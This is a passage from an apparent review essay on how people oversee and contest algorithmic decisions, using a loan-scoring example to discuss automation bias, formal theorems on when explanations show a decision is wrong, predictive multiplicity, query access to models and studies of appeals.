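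The second condition matters because organisations usually adopt a model when it predicts better than their staff. A reviewer who sees only what the model sees will be wrong in most disagreements with it. Judging by the switching rates in the student experiment, the AI was right in roughly six out of ten disagreements, so participants who always deferred to it would have done better than those who never did. When the decision is yes or no, overrides improve the results only if the reviewer is right in more than half of them.

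Those odds change when the officer has information the model did not use. Suppose the applicant shows the officer a contract for a new job that pays 3,200 a month. The explanation lists an income of 2,400, so the officer can see that the model has not counted the new job. With the new income the score is 46, and the officer can easily defend the override. If the explanation had already listed 3,200, the officer would have known not to count the job twice.

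The experiments with disappointing results mostly lacked both conditions. Participants judged job candidates, prisoners and students from a short profile and could not call anyone or consult other records. Results were more encouraging in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Green cites an evaluation that found that they overrode many of the tool's errors. The workers presumably knew things about the families that were not in the score. Still, none of the experiments described here varied how much effort checking took or gave some reviewers extra information, so the two conditions are an inference from the pattern of results and have not been tested directly.

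### Time, training and the freedom to disagree

The two conditions depend on the workplace as much as on the explanation. The fraud detector that Mestre and colleagues described would flag about 3,900 payments a day. Spending two minutes on each would take 130 hours, or more than sixteen analysts working eight-hour days. At a bank with two analysts, each payment would get about 15 seconds, which is too little time to call the cardholder, however good the explanation is.

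Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put experts in almost the same position. In four workshops, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which also comes to about 15 seconds each. Many tried to recheck every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases, and they asked for information about what the AI was good and bad at. For example, a grader who knows that the AI gives long answers too many points can check those first.

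Training helps reviewers, but Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab recommends providing it, along with data on reviewers' own performance and biases. Most jobs offer no such feedback. A loan officer, for example, rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and so cannot tell good overrides from bad ones.

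Reviewers also need permission to disagree without being penalized for it. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the things a reviewer needs, and note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. In interviews for the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Accepting also becomes the safe choice if an officer can accept a score with one click but has to write a justification and find a supervisor for every override. The bank could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted scores.

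Responsibility for these conditions is split between the developer and the deployer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reviews the likely causes of automation bias, which include tiredness, workload, training and screen design. The developer controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet the AI Act mentions automation bias only in the developer's duties, and requires only that reviewers can "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that developers will treat this as a duty to print a warning. They argue that the deployer's duty to appoint competent and properly supported reviewers should cover automation bias too.

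They also see a risk of overcorrection. A screen full of warnings could lead reviewers to distrust good advice, which would also harm applicants. It is also hard to prove afterwards that automation bias caused a wrong decision, since a single error may have other causes. Time stamps would help, because an officer who approved 200 refusals in ten minutes cannot have read the explanations.

### Review as cover for a flawed system

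Green thinks that better working conditions would not fix most human oversight policies. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials may use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. When police in London tested live facial recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they depart more harshly when the defendant is Black.

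He doubts that explanations change this. In the experiments he cites, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. In one experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors.

His second objection is that such policies let an agency adopt a system it would otherwise struggle to defend, by pointing to the human reviewer, and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not made the decision to use it.

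Courts have relied on human review in a similar way. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

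The experiments published since then mostly support his first objection. In the hiring study, almost nobody noticed that a system always favoured one gender, and the text explanations in the student study misled newcomers nearly as often as they helped them. But "unable" is too strong for reviewers in general. The workers in Allegheny County did catch errors, and most of the experiments used members of the public who had only a short profile to go on. Green accepts that better design could help somewhat. For instance, people rely less on wrong advice when they have to make a preliminary decision before they see it. This may also lead them to reject correct advice, since participants in the student study who took longer over their first choice were less willing to change it, and the AI was often right.

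Gaube and colleagues come closest to a reply. They agree that badly designed oversight can leave people with responsibility but no real control, and that explanations do not guarantee understanding. They propose dividing oversight among several people. The loan officer corrects single cases and reports suspicious patterns. Developers watch results across thousands of cases and retrain the model, and compliance staff can demand that they do so. This would deal with the scapegoating, provided that the loan officer's reports lead developers and compliance staff to make changes. So far, Gaube and colleagues have only filled in their template for four fields, including hiring and medical diagnosis, and have not shown that organisations that use it catch more errors.

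Green wants agencies to justify a system in writing before they use it, to include evidence that the planned human review works, and to obtain public approval. A bank could gather that evidence fairly cheaply by adding applications with known errors to the loan officers' queue, showing explanations with half of them, and counting how many errors the officers catch and how many sound decisions they overturn. This test would not answer Green's deeper complaint that even perfect reviewers make an unjust system easier to defend.

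## What evidence can show that a decision is wrong

If the loan officer lets a mistaken refusal through, the applicant may be the only person left with a reason to look for the mistake. An explanation of why the bank refused does not show whether the refusal was correct. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) therefore distinguishes contestation from justification and recourse. Justification concerns whether the bank should use its formula on anyone. The evidence is the formula's track record and its results for different groups. The developer and the bank have to produce this evidence because few applicants have the data or the training. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. An applicant who pays off 3,500 of debt and reapplies has treated the first refusal as correct. Contestation means challenging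 a decision as wrong to have it corrected, and the applicant has to find the error.

An explanation that helps someone get a better decision next time, known as recourse, can be useless for contesting the current one. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejects. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the experience, which helps Kenji if he plans to apply again but gives him no grounds for complaint. People can act on advice about experience, income or debt, but grounds for complaint often involve things they cannot change, such as race or age. The employer also has more reason to give advice, which may bring back a better candidate, than to reveal an error, which may bring a lawsuit.

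Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. Their account of contestation requires only enough evidence to trigger a review. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a formal account of the stricter standard for overturning a decision.

### Wrong about the person, or wrong about the data

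Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Nobody knows in advance who will, so the bank estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and lends if it exceeds a threshold, τ. Freiesleben and colleagues write y = 1 for someone who would in fact repay and y = 0 for someone who would not. The applicant's true data are x, and p(x) is the real probability that a person with those data repays. The bank has neither. It has the data on file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. With 1 for lending and 0 for refusing, three decisions can come apart:

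Right about the person: d* = y

What the true data warrant: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

What the bank does: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

A bank's decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from d*, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from d(x). "Normative" refers only to the bank's own aim, whatever others think of it.

Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 100 applicants have identical data, 70 of whom would repay. The bank refuses them all. The data justify each refusal, but 70 of the refusals are wrong about the applicant. To show this, those 70 applicants would need some further fact about themselves, because the 30 who would not repay have the same data.

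### What a clash with intuition proves

People often feel that something in an explanation cannot be right. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data and found that it refused a loan of 1,344 to an applicant who would have been approved for 1,382. LIME's linear formula also gave a larger request a positive weight. Legal scholars have suggested that explanations help people contest decisions by exposing such rules, which offend common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that common sense is correct in such a case and work out what follows.

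Theorem 1 in Freiesleben and colleagues' paper concerns counterfactuals. If two very similar people should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, it has made a mistake about one of them, but the theorem does not identify which. The researchers call a decision "somewhere contestable" when the model decides wrongly at some point within a small distance of the applicant's data, possibly at the applicant's own position.

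Slightly adapted, one of their counterexamples supposes that x is a single number between 0 and 1 and equals the real chance of repayment, so that p(x) = x. The bank lends above 0.5, but its model has learned the relationship badly:

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

Suppose an applicant's real chance of repaying a loan is 0.20, but a model estimates it at 0.4 and the bank refuses. For an applicant with a real chance of 0.26, the model would estimate 0.52 and the bank would lend. The first applicant objects that the two cases are nearly the same, and is right that the model has made a mistake. But the data justify refusal in both cases, so the mistake is the loan at 0.26, and the objection gives the bank a reason to refuse the second applicant.

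Theorem 2 covers the case where LIME gives an input a weight in the wrong direction. It proves even less, only that some probability estimate nearby is wrong. In the same example, the model's estimate falls as x rises past 0.5, though the real chance goes up. An applicant at 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, which is wrong but on the correct side of 0.5, so the bank rightly lends. The bank also decides correctly about everybody within 0.1 of this applicant. The theorem applies only if the average squared gap between LIME's line and the model is smaller than the variance that the line attributes to the input. With a worse fit, the wrong direction could come from LIME rather than the model.

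Theorem 3 deals with anchors, the rules under which a model nearly always gives the same result. Suppose everyone who meets condition A should get a loan, and an anchor shows that the model refuses all but a share δ of the people who meet condition B. If more than a share δ of all nearby cases meet both conditions, there are too few exceptions to cover them, so the model must be refusing somebody who deserves a loan. This result is weaker than it could be, because if A is correct and covers the applicant, the refusal is wrong and the applicant can show this without the anchor. In the counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues give, however, the person falls outside A.

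Common sense is also less reliable than the theorems assume. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who cannot legally sign the contract. Any cut-off also separates people who are almost the same. Under the loan formula, the refused applicant would get the loan with an income of 3,100 but not 3,099. The decision tree in the German Credit example was right about 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right more often, since 70% of applicants in the data are good risks. The example therefore shows how strange an explanation can look, but it doesn't show how strange explanations of working credit models usually are.

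These results rule out explanations as proof that a decision should be reversed, but an odd explanation can still be a good reason to look again. Discrimination is the main case in which a counterfactual can do more, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave it aside. Huang and Grote think that if changing only Kenji's race would have got him the job, this alone can justify a demand to revoke the decision. Often, other evidence is needed too. They discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose rejection for low-skilled service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests. His case relied on the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, but it also needed evidence that his illness had lowered the result and did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another candidate with the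 same counterfactual but worse reports would have had a weaker case.

### Wrong data

Suppose the missed payment in the bank's file belongs to someone else with the same name. The true score is then 46, so by its own rule the bank should have lent. Freiesleben and colleagues state in Theorem 5 that a decision was wrong if the model decides correctly on true data and a person proves that the true data would have produced the opposite decision.

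The bank could meanwhile truthfully tell this applicant that an income of 3,100 would have been enough. This is good advice on recourse, but it hides the error. An applicant who finds a job paying 700 more a month gets the loan with a score of 45, never hears about the namesake, and still has the false 8-point deduction on the next application.

Huang and Grote describe a similar case in which a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the record is out of date. A counterfactual that mentioned the ratio would alert her to the error, because she can work out the correct figure herself. But nothing ensures that the software will produce that counterfactual rather than one about, say, the size of the deposit. Huang and Grote propose showing applicants the record and asking them whether it is right, which is cheaper than generating explanations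 and more likely to catch the error.

Theorem 5 assumes that the model is correct, which no applicant can know. This hardly weakens the applicant's argument against the bank, because the bank could dispute the assumption only by saying that its own model is unreliable, which would not help it defend the refusal. A more serious limit is that many errors do not affect the decision. If the file overstated the applicant's debt by 500 and the missed payment were genuine, the corrected score would be 39. The applicant would be entitled to a correct file but would still not get the loan.

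### Equally good models that disagree

A second applicant's file accurately shows an income of 2,600, debts of 7,000 and one missed payment. The score is 44, and the bank refuses. But a formula that deducted 6 points for a missed payment instead of 8 might have predicted past repayments just as well, and this applicant would have scored 46. Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, such as the type of model and the random number that starts its training. When equally good models produce different results for the same person, researchers call this predictive multiplicity. They call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

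A bank that refuses when an equally accurate model would have lent faces a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes from earlier work. Freiesleben and colleagues put a number on it. They count only models that come from the same selection process, because those also reflect what the developers know about lending. For an applicant whose data are correct, Theorem 4 states:

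Pr(a model from this process decides wrongly) ≥ min(share of models that would lend, share that would refuse)

Suppose the bank trains 20 such models, of which 7 would lend to the second applicant and 13 would refuse. If the data warrant refusal, the 7 are wrong, a share of 0.35, and if the data warrant a loan, the 13 are wrong, a share of 0.65. The share of wrong models is therefore at least 0.35, even though nobody knows which decision the data warrant.

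That figure describes how the bank gets its models. If the bank picked one at random, it would run at least a 35% risk of deciding wrongly about this applicant. The figure is not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If the data warrant refusal, the refusal is right, however many other models disagree. Nor is the figure the applicant's chance of repaying the loan. It is also rough, because 20 models are a small sample. If the bank trained thousands, the share in favour of lending could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

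The split among the models is a strong reason for a person to review the second applicant's case, perhaps with more information, but it does not by itself show that the bank should lend. 13 of the 20 models rejected the application, and nobody would ask the bank to withdraw an equally doubtful approval. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversing a decision, but that goes too far for this applicant.

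Agreement between models does little to show that a decision is right. If all 20 models refused, the bound would be zero, but all 20 could still be wrong. For example, they would probably all refuse someone whose file wrongly included a namesake's long record of missed payments. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) stress this point in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, although they use disagreement between models as one way to choose which cases to send to a human expert.

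Good models disagree more often in some cases than in others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scoring models with similar accuracy and error gaps between groups, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of these people. Two random models gave the same answer 91% of the time, even though their weights differed considerably, and the disagreements were concentrated near the cut-off. Earlier studies of standard datasets often found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models may agree more because they had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a person's estimated risk for progress in rehabilitation.

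Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal" because nobody has to object to benefit from it. The rule cut the share of non-reoffenders labelled as risks from 43% to 28%, compared with the models they started their search from, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend this trade-off on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. That principle is harder to apply to lending, where a mistaken approval can leave the borrower with a debt they cannot pay. The rule also becomes more lenient as the number of models grows, since a single favourable one is enough.

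An arbitrary refusal matters less when the person has alternatives. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that some arbitrariness in hiring may be acceptable, because a candidate whom one company's model rejects can apply elsewhere. A borrower has no such alternative if every bank in the country buys its scores from the same agency. Developers can reduce the problem somewhat. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical decisions, found less multiplicity among larger models when the extra capacity also made them more accurate.

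Multiplicity also weakens recourse. The bank might tell the second applicant to reduce the debt to 6,500, then replace its model before the applicant has saved the money. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) notes that people who receive different predictions from different models are the most exposed to such updates.

Freiesleben and colleagues want deployers to tell each affected person how the models split. A bank would then have to train and check many models instead of one, and the result would depend on who chose them. An interested party can pick whichever equally accurate model suits it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore supports having someone independent choose the models to compare, and keeping dated versions of the model that made the decision.

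### Facts the model never considered

The second applicant missed the payment while in hospital after a road accident and paid in full a week later. The loan formula counts missed payments but has no input for the reason. A loan officer who saw the hospital letter might well conclude that this applicant is a better risk than most people with a score of 44.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if adding it to the data would change the decision that the data warrant. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating on an essay, and the student produces early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given the essay alone, but it no longer is once this evidence is added. Overruling evidence is usually the closest an applicant can get to showing that a decision is wrong about them. Some applicants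 have none to offer, such as someone who would repay a loan only because of a future lottery win.

Theorem 6 is meant to show why a deployer should listen. It states that if the bank uses the best possible model for the information it has, extra information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, this holds only when the threshold is 50%. Suppose the bank lends only to applicants whose probability of repaying is above 80%, and 85 out of 100 similar applicants would repay. It lends to them all and is wrong about 15. The bank then learns a new fact that divides them into two groups of 50. In the first group 48 would repay, and in the second 37 would. The bank now refuses the second group, because its repayment rate is only 74%, and is wrong about 2 + 37 = 39 people.

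The bank is nevertheless better off. A threshold of 80% makes sense if an unpaid loan costs four times as much as a good loan earns. If each unpaid loan counts as 4 and each refused good loan as 1, the bank's losses fall from 60 to 45. The argument for considering new evidence therefore still holds when mistakes are weighted by what they cost the bank, but considering it may lead the bank to refuse more good applicants.

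A hospital letter is also hard to weigh in practice, because the bank has no model that includes such letters. The applicant has to argue that the letter changes the odds enough to change the decision, and the two sides end up negotiating. Applicants will submit only the facts that favour them, and a sensible loan officer would take that selectivity into account.

Explanations can help people find evidence that a decision is wrong, which makes them more useful here than the theorems about them might suggest. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. A counterfactual explanation shows that the model would not have predicted a high risk if he ate meat, presumably because it has picked up that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron, so the usual reason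 for the prediction doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual can lead him to raise this diagnosis, which might show that the model is wrong, though the counterfactual alone does not. He needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to make the connection.

### Testing the model oneself

The applicant with the namesake would benefit from knowing whether the missed payment changed the decision, but this may not be in the bank's letter. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which lets an affected person see the model's output for a limited set of inputs they choose. The applicant enters the same income and debt with no missed payments, sees a score of 46, and learns that the bank statement is worth looking for. Huang and Grote similarly propose letting people test several counterfactuals of their own. This makes it harder for a deployer to mention only the explanations that suit it.

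*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes how a right to query a decision-making model could work. A person would have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to request access and could then make up to 50 queries, answered by the version of the model that made the decision. In one example, a hiring system gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 in a query, the score rises to 0.71. She does not automatically get the job, but the employer has to justify the difference.

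Huang and Grote accept a cap on queries because each answer adds to the risks that explanations already pose to privacy and trade secrets. Four well-chosen queries that return scores would reveal the whole loan formula, but fifty would reveal much less about a model with hundreds of inputs.

But 50 can also be too few. Huang and Grote describe a model that would reject a candidate if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if both were. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this. Even with only one alternative for each of six suspect characteristics, there are 63 combinations to test.

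Many people would not know what to test. Behm, for instance, may not have realised that his illness had anything to do with a personality test. Huang and Grote compare such people to a patient who knows everything about their own life but cannot tell which part of it is causing a headache, whereas a doctor can find out by asking the right questions. They suggest that case workers who know the law, the field and the model could help people use their queries well. A case worker on the bank's payroll would have the same conflict of interest as the bank. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

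Either side could also abuse the access. Applicants could learn which inputs to manipulate, and Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people would be best able to do so. A company could program its system to recognise test queries and give them unobjectionable answers, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart's countermeasures include unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently.

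Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 out of 109 cases, while those without it won 1 out of 11. Among people with access, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference to the outcome. These figures fit the argument, but they cannot show that access causes people to win. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and judges may be more likely to order disclosure when a case is strong. Stewart also coded all the cases himself, and in doubtful ones he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so his measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. He describes the findings as diagnostic, not causal.

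### Holding deployers to their own standards

Freiesleben and colleagues argue from the deployer's own commitments. A bank that says it lends to people who will repay should care about proof that an applicant will repay. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, so an argument that the bank already accepts in principle is useful. They also suggest that the GDPR may already give individuals rights to much of this evidence.

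But the bank may want something other than timely repayment. It may refuse small loans because they cost too much to process, or prefer customers who repay late and pay fees. Proof that an applicant would repay on time then gives the bank no reason to lend. Even a bank that wants to lend to good borrowers may decide that rechecking one file costs more than losing one customer. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that interests often conflict, but leave open who would supply the evidence and who would mediate when they do. Huang and Grote assume conflict from the start, but consider only fully automated decisions. If a loan officer had the final say, the applicant would also need to know how the officer interpreted the score.

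Theorems 4 and 5 do not combine into a single proof, because Theorem 5 assumes the model is correct and Theorem 4 starts from doubt that it is. An applicant can still use both by arguing in the alternative, as lawyers do, that the model is unreliable and that, even if it is reliable, it should have received the right data.

The formal account does not cover challenges to the standards themselves. A student may think that a school should not penalise the use of AI in essays, and evidence about who wrote the essay is irrelevant to that objection. The account also does not cover unfairness that arises when past injustice has shaped the data. If lenders used to charge people in one district higher interest, more of those people will have defaulted, and the true data may warrant lower scores there. A refusal could then be correct under both of Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions and still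 be unfair.

In the loan formula, an applicant can dispute the 8 points for a missed payment with evidence, because they are an estimate of how much riskier people who have missed one are. But the cut-off of 45 depends on how much risk the bank is willing to take, and neither a corrected file nor a hospital letter can show that the bank should take more.

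## How people challenge decisions in practice

Evidence helps only once someone with authority looks at it. A refused applicant whose file contains a namesake's missed payment has to learn that a scoring model was involved, obtain an explanation that mentions the missed payment, and find the bank statement that disproves it. The statement then has to reach someone who can change the decision, and that person has to address it in their answer. A challenge that fails at one step usually fails altogether. If four out of five wrongly refused applicants who reached each step got through it, only about a third would complete all five.

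### Where challenges end

Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, describe a similar sequence from earlier research. It includes separate notices of the decision and of the possibility of contesting it. An applicant can know exactly why the bank refused a loan without knowing that the bank would reconsider. Knowing that software was used also matters, because the EU rules grant an explanation only on request, and someone who assumes that a loan officer read the application has no reason to ask how a model scored it.

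Hirsbrunner and colleagues argue that when an applicant disputes the explanation, the operator of the system should have to show that the decision was fair and followed the rules. This would greatly help the applicant with the namesake, who could need years of statements to prove that they had never missed a payment, whereas the bank only has to produce the record and check whose date of birth is on it. But the operator cannot carry the whole burden of proof, because only the applicant knows about facts such as a stay in hospital.

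The next difficulty is finding the right person to complain to. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), which is about American government agencies, distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from identifying who is responsible for it. Feature attributions and counterfactuals help only with the first, so an applicant who has both may still have only a call centre to write to. The right person also depends on the complaint. For example, a loan officer can correct the payment record but cannot change the 8 points.

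Even a challenge that reaches the right person can end in a one-line letter confirming the refusal. The applicant then cannot tell whether anyone read the bank statement, and has little to show a regulator or a court. Article 22 of the GDPR includes a right to contest automated decisions, but State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The explanation dialogues* that neither the regulation nor the official guidance specifies what form this right should take. They presume that it entitles people to an adequate response. In such a response, the bank might write that the statement covers a different account, or that it has corrected the file and the score is now 46.

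Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would need to contest an accusation of illegal holiday letting. The accusation came from a model that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use. Participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to understand the information. They also wanted support from the city and from others in the same position, and a clear account of who was responsible. A better-written letter would not provide much of this, because it requires help from people. The accusation was hypothetical, so the interviews show what people expect to need rather than where real challenges fail.

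### What explanations do to the people who receive them

An explanation could encourage a challenge by exposing something to object to, or discourage one by making the decision seem reasonable. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional case in which a bank refused a loan to an applicant called Kim. About half learned how much each piece of information had counted and which changes would have secured the loan. The others saw only what information the bank had requested. The researchers also varied whether Kim could appeal, whether a bank employee checked uncertain cases, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

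People who saw the explanations rated the information Kim received as much fairer. The researchers had also expected explanations to help people question the procedure, including which facts the bank used and how, but found no evidence that they did. If anything, people who saw explanations were more inclined to think the bank treated everyone consistently.

The choice of inputs may be the reason. Explanations led people to question the procedure in an earlier study, but its inputs included gender, which Yurrita and colleagues left out because it is legally protected. Participants generally found the remaining inputs fair and relevant. They also had little information about the system as a whole, and 51 of the 134 people who saw explanations asked for more about the process or the algorithm. Faith in the technology was another obstacle, as 39 of the 267 participants thought using an algorithm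 helped remove human bias.

Participants saw the process as fairer when Kim could appeal, either by submitting new information or by asking for a new human reviewer. But they still tended to disagree that Kim had a voice in it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new reviewer. Forty-seven participants wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with a person.

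*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports sharper criticism of counterfactuals. In its experiment, 252 people imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan, and saw which changes would have got it approved. Sixty-nine were confused about why the algorithm required those particular changes, and a few suspected that it was "predatory" or "sketchy". These reactions were reasonable, because in the example that introduced the explanations, the applicant would have got the loan by earning less and borrowing more.

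Every participant saw counterfactuals, so the experiment cannot show that people would have complained less without them. Later researchers have cited it as evidence that counterfactuals lead people to challenge the system, a stronger claim than the results support. Together with the study about Kim, the experiment suggests that people question a system when something in its explanation looks wrong and accept it when everything looks sensible. This tendency gives applicants little protection against a false but plausible explanation like the one in the bank's letter.

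VanNostrand and colleagues also compared counterfactuals that gave single values with counterfactuals that gave ranges. People who saw ranges were better at predicting the algorithm's decisions. Many of those who saw single values guessed by how close an application was to those values, which is unreliable. The bank therefore has a practical reason to write "any debt of 5,500 or less". But people who saw ranges also trusted the algorithm's decisions more, although both groups were judging the same algorithm with the same odd preferences.

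### When fewer appeals are good news

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI (ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 2026). Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

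In the study, a general description of how an AI works was enough on its own to lower people's intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the reasons in the particular case. Yet a general description doesn't show whether the AI decided that case correctly. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, but a court can explain a bad ruling as respectfully as a good one.

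Appeals cost money and delay other people's cases, so an explanation is useful if it persuades someone with a hopeless case to give up, but harmful if it persuades someone with a good case to do the same. The Dublin results do not separate sound rulings from unsound ones, so they are consistent with either effect. Participants were also saying what they would do about an imaginary case, and they might be less forgiving after losing a real one.

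Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 400 appeal, including 50 of the wrongly refused. With explanations, only 200 appeal. If those 200 include 80 of the wrongly refused, the explanations have helped people recognise a good case. If they include only 25, the explanations have discouraged good appeals. The bank's managers would see the same fall in appeals in both cases.

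The success rate can mislead them too. If reviewers always reach the right answer, one appeal in eight succeeds both without explanations (50 of 400) and in the bad scenario (25 of 200). The number of successful appeals is more informative, since it rises from 50 to 80 in the good scenario and falls to 25 in the bad one. The bank could also recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

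An example in official GDPR guidance seems more likely to reassure applicants than to inform them. In the example, which State and colleagues report, a lender explains that credit scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions" and that it regularly tests its methods to keep them fair. The applicant with the namesake cannot check either claim, and neither mentions the missed payment.

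### True explanations that people cannot use

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of a fictional bank's credit decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The explanations included SHAP attributions and contrastive examples, which show a similar applicant who got a different result. The researchers wanted to know whether the explanations helped people understand the decisions and verify that they were lawful and fair.

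The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and saw weaknesses in how well they helped people exercise their rights. Opinions on whether the methods complied with the GDPR were mixed, and none clearly did. Their views depended largely on whether an explanation would let someone use those rights. The group was small, but applicants without legal training are unlikely to find the same charts easier to understand. Even a clearer chart of one refusal would not show results by group, which a lawyer often needs to check for discrimination.

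Organisations increasingly let language models write explanations in plain prose, which is easier to read. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested 20 language models on explaining refusals under seven sets of fixed rules, three covering American public benefits and four controlling access to computer systems. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. One model correctly explained that the assets were too high. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse again because of the home.

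Arunkumar states exactly when acting on an explanation can work. Call each set of facts that is enough by itself for a refusal a reason, R, and let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the person may change. Some change to those facts can reverse the decision if and only if

C shares at least one fact with every R

The family's case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. The explanation cites only the assets, so C has nothing in common with {home}. The bank's original formula does not have this problem, because enough extra income makes up for any debt. The problem is common in benefit rules, where a single condition is often enough to disqualify someone.

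The share of explanations that met this condition ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 99% for the best, and the five leading commercial models all reached at least 92%. When a refusal had several unconnected reasons, checking whether the stated reasons were true was no better than chance at identifying the explanations that would fail. A strong language model could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Most of the weaker models also did better when told to list every rule behind the refusal.

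These percentages do not show how often real applicants get bad advice, because Arunkumar selected refusals with several reasons. The standard instructions also asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which encourages a model to leave things out. But the problem affects appeals as well as new applications. If the family proves that the agency overvalued its assets, the family still gets no housing, because the other reason for refusal remains. If the agency stated every reason at the start, the family could avoid a pointless appeal or contest both reasons at once.

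### Alone or together, in court or outside it

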